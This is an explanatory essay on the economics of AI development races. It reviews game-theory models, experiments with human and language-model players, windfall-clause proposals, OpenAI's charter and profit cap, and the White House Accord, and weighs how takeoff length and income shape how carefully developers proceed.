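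The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at the 90% cap than at the 60% cap, and that players' attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Results at the 10% cap, which the researchers added later, differed significantly from those at the other two. The paper's discussion describes less Unsafe play at the higher caps, though one of its captions gives the opposite direction.

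The best predictor of a player's choice was what the rival had just done. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen it. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Falling behind was associated with more Unsafe play only after both players had just chosen Safe, and the result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. The researchers hadn't planned these analyses before the study, and they warn against interpreting the results as causal.

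*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared how language models and people played the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, GPT-5.4-nano 54% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%. The models also reacted differently to the risk cap. The paper reports the rate of Unsafe choices across whole races for five of the seven models.

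| Risk cap | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

Each figure comes from only ten races. Claude Opus 5 responded most strongly to the cap, choosing Unsafe almost always at the lowest cap and almost never at the highest. People varied much more than copies of the same model did. In races with three to five players, the two OpenAI models that Pham and colleagues tested did not become steadily more reckless as the number of players rose. The round payments also changed, though, so this is a poor test of Armstrong and colleagues' result.

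A model can also play plausibly without understanding the game. In a separate check, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Telling a model to act as a risk-lover instead of a cautious executive made it choose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often, depending on the model. A company that let AI agents make such decisions could get very different results from small changes in how it described the task.

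The experiment with human players is modest evidence that people copy each other's recklessness. It is weaker evidence about disasters that harm everyone, because only the winner was at risk. The players were also strangers playing for small sums, and they may not behave like executives who answer to boards and regulators.

### The windfall clause

If a wide gap between winning and losing makes races dangerous, developers could promise in advance to narrow it. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a *windfall clause*, in which a developer commits to give a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. A company that thinks such profits unlikely gives up little by signing. O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted to spread the benefits of AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines whether the clause would also make the race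 safer.

They add two quantities to Armstrong and colleagues' model. The first, t, is the share of the prize that every developer pledges to give away if it wins. The second, d, is how bad a developer considers this use of the money, on the same scale as e. At d = 0, it values the donations as much as its own profits, and at d = 1, it considers them no better than a disaster. A successful winner now gets 1 − t × d, and the gap between winning and losing shrinks from e to e × (1 − t). The developers therefore race as if enmity were

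Effective enmity = e × (1 − t) / (1 − t × d)

For the leader with a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.8, a pledge has these effects if d is 0.4.

| Share pledged | Effective enmity | Leader's safety | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 83% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The leader gains from pledging to give away most of its prize, because without the pledge it has a 75% chance of getting nothing. The leader's best pledge is the smallest one that makes complete safety possible. Bova and colleagues find that developers are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. In the example, even a leader that disliked the donations twice as much (d = 0.8) could make a pledge that left it no worse off than making none.

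The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company has to make the sacrifice alone, but any one company can block it by refusing. The leader gains only if it agrees that the race is dangerous. A company that considers its project completely safe would expect only to lose by signing, and companies often think highly of their own precautions.

The windfall clause remains a proposal. As far as public statements show, no leading AI company has signed one.

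### OpenAI's two promises

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before it does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter leaves the details to individual agreements, but a typical condition would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

In the race model, a follower that keeps a promise to stop competing no longer forces the leader to cut corners. The leader could then be completely safe if there were only two teams, but a third team would still limit how safe it could be. Suppose the teams' capabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and e is 0.8. If the second team keeps its promise, the leader's effective lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3, and its safety rises only from 0.25 to 0.375. The leader would gain more if the second team also helped it work faster.

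OpenAI kept the charter when it restructured in October 2025, but there is no public sign that it has applied the pledge. The condition is hard to apply because OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI. When several companies are within months of each other, each can find a reason to keep competing. A rival also has no obvious way to enforce the charter.

The second promise limited profits. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion. Anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The cap didn't affect smaller returns, so it would have weakened the incentive to race only if the prize was enormous.

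Even a one-sided promise of this kind can help in the race model if the leading company makes it. Suppose only the leader in the example pledges half of its prize, again with d at 0.4. The follower's payoff from a safe defeat rises from 0.2 to 0.4, so it has less reason to overtake, and the leader's safety rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

OpenAI no longer has the cap. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the cap had made sense when one dominant AGI effort seemed likely, but not in a world with many great AGI companies. The restructuring that October gave investors ordinary shares, with no limit on their value, and left the nonprofit with about 26% of the company. Altman's argument is reasonable if competition will keep any one company's profits down, but in that case the cap would have cost investors nothing. It would have mattered most if one company came to dominate after all.

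### Enforcement and power

The history of the cap shows that a company can drop a promise before anyone needs it. In the years before AGI, a company may change its legal form, its leaders or its view of the future, and the investors it depends on have good reason to ask for better terms.

Bova and colleagues argue that a windfall clause would be more durable, because developers who learn where they stand in the race would usually still prefer the clause to having none. This argument applies only until somebody wins, since the winner has already avoided disaster and can only lose by paying. In the example with a pledge of 83%, keeping the promise leaves the winner with 0.67 instead of 1. Bova and colleagues recognise this problem and cite O'Keefe and colleagues' worry that a company with a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. If rivals expect the winner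 to break its promise, the promise doesn't make them any less eager to win.

A government could help by holding some of the money or shares in advance. Like a tax on the profits, this works only while the winner still has to obey the government.

Power is also harder to give away than money. Suppose that 0.3 of an enmity of 0.8 comes from lost profits and 0.5 from fear of what the winner could do with its power. A promise that removed the whole financial gap would still leave e at about 0.5, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 would have a safety level of 0.4 instead of 1. The financial part may be even smaller if the rivals are countries. Tan considers making developers deposit money that they would lose if they deployed an AGI without an independent safety certificate, but concedes that a developer might consider dominance worth the lost deposit.

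Reducing the other part of e would require giving rivals some say in what the winning AI does. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams into joint projects or agreeing on common aims, which would lower both enmity and the number of competitors. A joint project would still concentrate a great deal of power, and teams would join only if they trusted its rules to hold after it succeeded.

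## How the length of takeoff changes the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its precautions once, and then the race ends. A real takeoff lasts months or years, and in that time developers earn money, watch each other and learn how to make their systems safer. A longer takeoff could therefore make them either more careful or less careful.

Gan's November 2026 model, the source of the earlier example of a rival three months behind, includes the time developers have for safety research but leaves out what they earn during takeoff.

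### Research, safety knowledge and danger

Each developer divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. It picks a research share, x, at the start and keeps it to the end. Safety research always gets 5%, and customers get the rest. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do, and using four times as much of it for research doubles the pace. At a research share of 50%, which Gan treats as full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months. For other shares,

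Length of takeoff in months = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(0.5 / x))

Halving the share to 25% adds only about four months, because a slower developer does more of its research later, when it has many more chips.

Catastrophe can come from using an AI system, which adds risk every month, or from training a more capable one, which adds risk with each gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both risks, and a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%. A developer that slows down reaches each level knowing more about safety, but also spends more months at that level.

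Gan adds up the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole takeoff to get the *cumulative hazard*, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so the full-speed value of 1.39 means a 75% chance. Three quarters of this hazard comes in the second half of the capability range, which the developers cross in the last three months.

Every developer keeps a stake, B, and one of them also wins a prize, Π, unless a catastrophe at any developer wipes out all the stakes and the prize. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds of winning the prize against a rival by e^κ, where κ, the *contest sensitivity*, is 0.075 in the baseline.

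### When a developer accepts another month

Gan defines the *value of a month*, V, as the amount by which the cumulative hazard, H, falls when all developers take one month longer. If V is 1%, a month's delay lowers H by 0.01.

The baseline has three developers (N = 3) and a discount rate, r, of 0.25% a month. If each developer's stake is 100 and the prize is 300, the prize share is

π = Π / (Π + N × B) = 300 / 600 = 0.5

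Each developer has a one-in-three chance of the prize, so it expects 200 in all. If it alone finishes a month later, it loses 0.25% of this to discounting. Its chance of winning also falls by about 1.7 percentage points (κ × 1/3 × 2/3), which reduces its expected value by another 5, or 2.5%. In general, the loss from the lower chance of winning is κ(N − 1)π / N.

In return, it removes only the hazard from its own research, which is V / N. It accepts the delay if

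V / N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π / N

Multiplying by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 0.75% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3% a month

If a rule binds all the developers, they all finish a month later, so nobody's chance of winning changes and all of V counts. The condition for delaying is then V ≥ r, or 0.25% a month. A racing developer therefore refuses delays that remove up to 33 times as much hazard as the developers would require if they decided jointly.

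In the baseline, each extra month of delay removes less hazard than the one before. Developers slow down until V falls to their threshold, so a lower threshold means a longer takeoff.

### Racing compared with a common rule

| Arrangement | Research share | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
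| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The first row is an input, and the other rows are results. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, assumed the 50% research share, and chose κ so that racing developers would pick that share. The common rule is also the best one for the developers themselves, but it leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else and what users lose by waiting.

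A research share of 0.06% is hard to take literally, because computing power would grow about 2,900-fold over 69 months while the developers used almost none of it for research. Somebody would have to pay for those chips, and the model includes no paying customers. The rule with a 12-month limit is easier to imagine, but it leaves a nearly 50% chance of catastrophe.

Racing developers go faster than they would under the common rule because they compete for the prize and because each counts only a third of the danger its speed adds. The contest's share of the difference depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the common rule. If each developer instead starts by counting all the danger from its own research, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining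 39%. The average of the two shares, 65%, is the contest's Shapley value. The two causes reinforce each other, because a developer that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every private reason to hurry.

The prize matters less if the takeoff is safer, because a developer that thinks the danger is small doesn't need a large prize to race. When Gan sets the full-speed chance of catastrophe at 25%, the contest explains 69% of the gap if he removes the contest first and 20% if he removes it second, averaging 44%. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8%, no value of κ produces the assumed 50% research share, because discounting alone would make developers go faster than that. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, although his figure should be higher than theirs because it assumes a takeoff at full speed.

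### Shorter and longer takeoffs

Gan also varies the length of the full-speed takeoff. In every row of the table, κ is 0.075 and a 50% research share gives a 75% chance of catastrophe.

| Takeoff at 50% research | Research share when racing | Actual length when racing | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Length under common rule | Chance under common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 95% | 7 months | 77% | 63 months | 9.8% |
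| 12 months | 95% | 9.4 months | 79% | 65 months | 7.9% |
| 18 months | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| 24 months | 37% | 26 months | 70% | 74 months | 4.8% |
| 36 months | 33% | 39 months | 66% | 84 months | 3.8% |

Developers race harder in a short takeoff because the same danger is concentrated in fewer months, which makes delay much less valuable. At a 50% research share, an extra month of safety knowledge removes about 11% of the hazard whether the takeoff lasts 9 or 18 months, but an extra month of exposure adds 6.4% in a 9-month takeoff and only 2.6% in an 18-month one.

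This result depends on the assumption that the danger ends when the takeoff does, for example because a very capable AI that is still under control helps to align its successors. If the finished system stayed dangerous, reaching it early wouldn't shorten developers' exposure to the danger, so they wouldn't have this reason to hurry through a short takeoff. Hurrying would also leave them with less safety knowledge when they faced the most capable system.

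The table may understate how much a long takeoff helps, because κ probably falls as takeoff lengthens. A three-month lead means a large difference in capability if takeoff lasts nine months, but a small one that customers might hardly notice if it lasts three years. In the 18-month baseline, halving κ lowers the research share to 8% and the chance of catastrophe to 49%, while doubling it raises them to 95% and 81%. *Information Hazards in AI Races* likewise finds that races are usually at least as dangerous when small leads matter more.

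Gan also tried choosing a new κ for each takeoff length so that developers would still pick a 50% research share. No value works for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, because a developer whose rivals chose 50% would do better either by almost stopping or by going as fast as it could.

### The prize share and the value profile

Gan doesn't discuss value profiles, but the prize share, π, offers a way to compare them. Under this interpretation of his model, a gradual profile makes π smaller because it raises the stakes that developers keep and lowers the prize.

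Suppose the prize is what the last team earned in the earlier example when rivals needed ten years to match it. Suppose also that there are three developers, each with a business worth 100 that only a catastrophe would destroy. Gan's formula then gives these thresholds.

| Value profile | Prize | Prize share | Hazard a month of delay must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final insight (0, 0, 100) | 300 | 50% | 8.3% |
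| Late stages (5, 15, 80) | 240 | 44% | 7.4% |
| Gradual (30, 35, 35) | 105 | 26% | 4.6% |

The gradual case is close to one that Gan calculated. With π at 0.25 instead of 0.5 and κ unchanged, developers cut their research share from 50% to 8.4%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. With π at 0.75, they raise their research share to the maximum of 95%, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81%.

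How quickly rivals catch up matters even more than the profile. If they need only three months, the final insight is worth 7.5 to the winner, π is about 2%, and the threshold falls to 1.1%. But if the developers have no other business and the losers get nothing, π is 1 however small the prize is, and the threshold is almost 16%. A final insight is therefore most dangerous when rivals take a long time to catch up or have no other business to fall back on.

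### Income during the takeoff

A takeoff is economically slow when products earn money before the last step. Gan counts only what developers have at the end, so they gain nothing from these products in his model. Adding that income to the model could slow the race or speed it up.

Income from existing products gives developers a reason to wait if the finished system will replace those products. In the baseline, each developer expects 200 at the end. If it also earns 1 a month until then, finishing a month later brings in an extra 0.5% of that amount, twice what it loses through discounting. The threshold for a racing developer then falls from about 8.3% to 6.8%. Under a common rule, the developers would gain from delay even if it didn't improve safety. Research would also reduce income, an effect Gan leaves out, because chips used for research can't serve customers.

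But a developer with a better system usually earns more, so moving faster can bring in more money every month, not only at the end. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that earn profits throughout, and each firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. A long takeoff then involves many small contests. Losing the last one matters less, but a firm that slows down starts losing money immediately.

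Income can also pay for faster research. In Gan's model, computing power grows at a fixed rate, so firms that earn more from customers can't buy more chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. When there are few, more resources can make the race safer because firms also spend more on safety. Above a critical number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, and more resources make the race more dangerous.

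In an article from her university (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains why firms race at an expected loss, using the same reasoning that leads Tan's developers to deploy at an expected loss. In her account, though, the number of competitors determines whether firms race at an expected loss.

Profits during the takeoff may attract more competitors. With Gan's baseline prize and stakes, the threshold rises from 5.0% for two developers to 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. This assumes that the number of developers doesn't affect the total hazard at a given research share. If each new developer instead adds its own danger, research shares can fall as more enter, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover up to five developers.

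*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows, however, that even when there are profits to be made, firms may delay entering so that they can learn from others' experiments at no cost.

Income therefore makes a slow takeoff safer mainly when a few established developers earn it and would lose it in a catastrophe. It is more likely to make the race worse if it goes to whoever has the newest model, or if it funds many new competitors.

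### When developers can react to each other

The developers in Gan's model choose their research shares once, so none can slow down on condition that the others do too. If all of them adopted the common rule's research share, each would gain by speeding up again, so a voluntary agreement would fail.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can change speed at any time. Safety advances at a fixed fraction, g, of the fastest possible development speed, and there is no danger as long as capability stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. At full speed, a firm's own development raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's lowers them at a rate β. Two firms that begin level at the safety limit can *pace*, which means advancing only as fast as safety does, or race ahead of it. The outcome depends on the effective hazard of racing, which is the constant rate of disaster that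 would make racing worth the same to them:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both pacing and racing can sustain themselves.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing can sustain itself but permanent racing can't.

The lower limit is how much faster both firms' profits grow when both race than when both pace. If the danger is smaller than this, they prefer to race. The upper limit is how much faster one firm's profits grow when it races and its rival's speed doesn't change. Between the limits, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither gains by slowing down while the other races.

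With α at 20% a year, β at 16% and g at one half, the limits are 2% and 10% a year. If β were only 4%, because firms mostly won new customers instead of taking each other's, the limits would be 8% and 10%. Firms that profit mainly at each other's expense gain little from racing together, so they have more room to hold back together. Faster safety progress lowers both limits and also makes pacing easier.

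Pacing can therefore work without a government if the danger is high enough and each firm expects the other to respond. Hidden capabilities make this harder because a firm that races in secret builds up a lead before its rival notices and reacts. Between the two limits, pacing survives only if the delay before the rival reacts is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing an outside evaluator, such as METR, in each company could shorten it.

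Income also matters in *Racing to Ruin*, a companion study by Fudenberg and Koh (2026). In its model, firms that stop developing can't restart, but they keep earning from what they have built. A firm whose rival has stopped should stop too once the danger of going further exceeds the growth in profit from doing so. But if it takes time to find out whether a rival has stopped, each firm would prefer to stop second. If finding out takes too long, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. A slow takeoff helps to the extent that it gives firms valuable products that keep earning money after they stop.

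The models differ on what happens if just one developer holds back. In Gan's model, when one of the three developers cuts its research share from 50% to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop a little over a quarter as large as the one from a common rule. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, competitors should slow down when one firm makes a convincing commitment to safety, and all of them can end up better off.

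Gan shows why one developer's restraint could lead the others to either slow down or speed up. It raises their chances of winning, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe. But it can also make the contest between them closer, so that each month gained has more effect on who wins. With three developers, a small act of restraint makes the others slow down only if the prize is more than three times each developer's stake. At a prize share of 0.25, the prize only equals the stake, so they would speed up slightly. A gradual value profile may therefore make the race less intense overall, but also make one developer's restraint less useful for slowing the others.

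### Developers who fall behind

Economists studied races with several stages long before they studied AI. Fudenberg and Koh trace models of multistage patent races to a 1983 study by Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole. In these models, firms see each other's progress and respond to it. A firm that falls behind may become discouraged and give up, or it may leapfrog the leader at a later stage.

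If a follower would have to spend 20 more to compete for a prize of 100 and has a 10% chance of winning, it should quit, because it expects to receive only 10. If a new method could take it past the leader and raises its chance to 30%, it should continue. Once every follower has quit, the leader can slow down without being overtaken.

A longer takeoff has more stages, so the leader has more chances to extend its lead and followers have more chances to overtake it. Income along the way also affects whether the follower stays in the race. If improving its current product would bring in another 15, the follower with a 10% chance of winning sees its expected return rise from 10 to 25, and it stays. Gradual returns can therefore keep weak developers in a race they would have abandoned if all the value depended on a final insight, and the leader still has to worry about them.

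In Gan's model, developers can't quit halfway or change speed after a setback. The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment couldn't quit either, so their behaviour is a poor guide to whether a losing company would give up.

*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) comes closer to modeling a race with leapfrogging. Its two competitors gain knowledge partly by luck, so the one behind can catch up or overtake. In each period, they decide whether to build the technology or wait until they understand it better. They can also build a less capable version that they understand well enough to make safer. A leader can therefore also use a long takeoff to finish with a less capable system, instead of waiting for its best one to become safe.

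### Open publication

In Gan's model, developers would voluntarily slow to the common rule's pace if each immediately published everything it learned about capabilities. Nobody could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would also move all three forward, and would bring its own finishing date closer by only a third as much as it would without publication, while adding the same danger. The condition for accepting a month of delay then becomes V ≥ r, as under the common rule.

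This reluctance to fund shared knowledge can also stop early steps from happening at all. It helps here only because going slowly is safer. In practice, publication is slower and less complete, and any delay before it brings back part of the contest. Foreign rivals can also use whatever anyone publishes.

### The White House Accord

The United States has chosen an arrangement that doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally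 binding".

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies said in December that they would set up the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have board committees review their compliance by then.

In Gan's model, these measures leave the threshold at 8.3%, because each developer still gains just as much from finishing early. They could reduce the danger by making developers do more safety work, but developers would use some of the added safety to go faster. If every developer raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing developers would increase their research share from 50% to 75%, leaving less for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, whereas under a common rule it would be 4% with the same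 safety share. If the audits instead made safety research 25% more productive, the chance would fall to 63% if developers kept the same speed, but only to 66% once they sped up.

Gan doesn't model the audits themselves. An auditor that found a serious fault might persuade a board to delay a release. The audit reports could also help rivals trust each other if the companies shared them, but the accord doesn't require this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds only limited evidence on whether voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

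A common rule on research speed would be harder to arrange. Competitors that agree to slow their research may face questions under competition law, and a developer that secretly broke the rule would improve its chance of winning the prize. Gan thinks the law could treat agreements on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but his model doesn't show that such an exemption would be harmless to customers.
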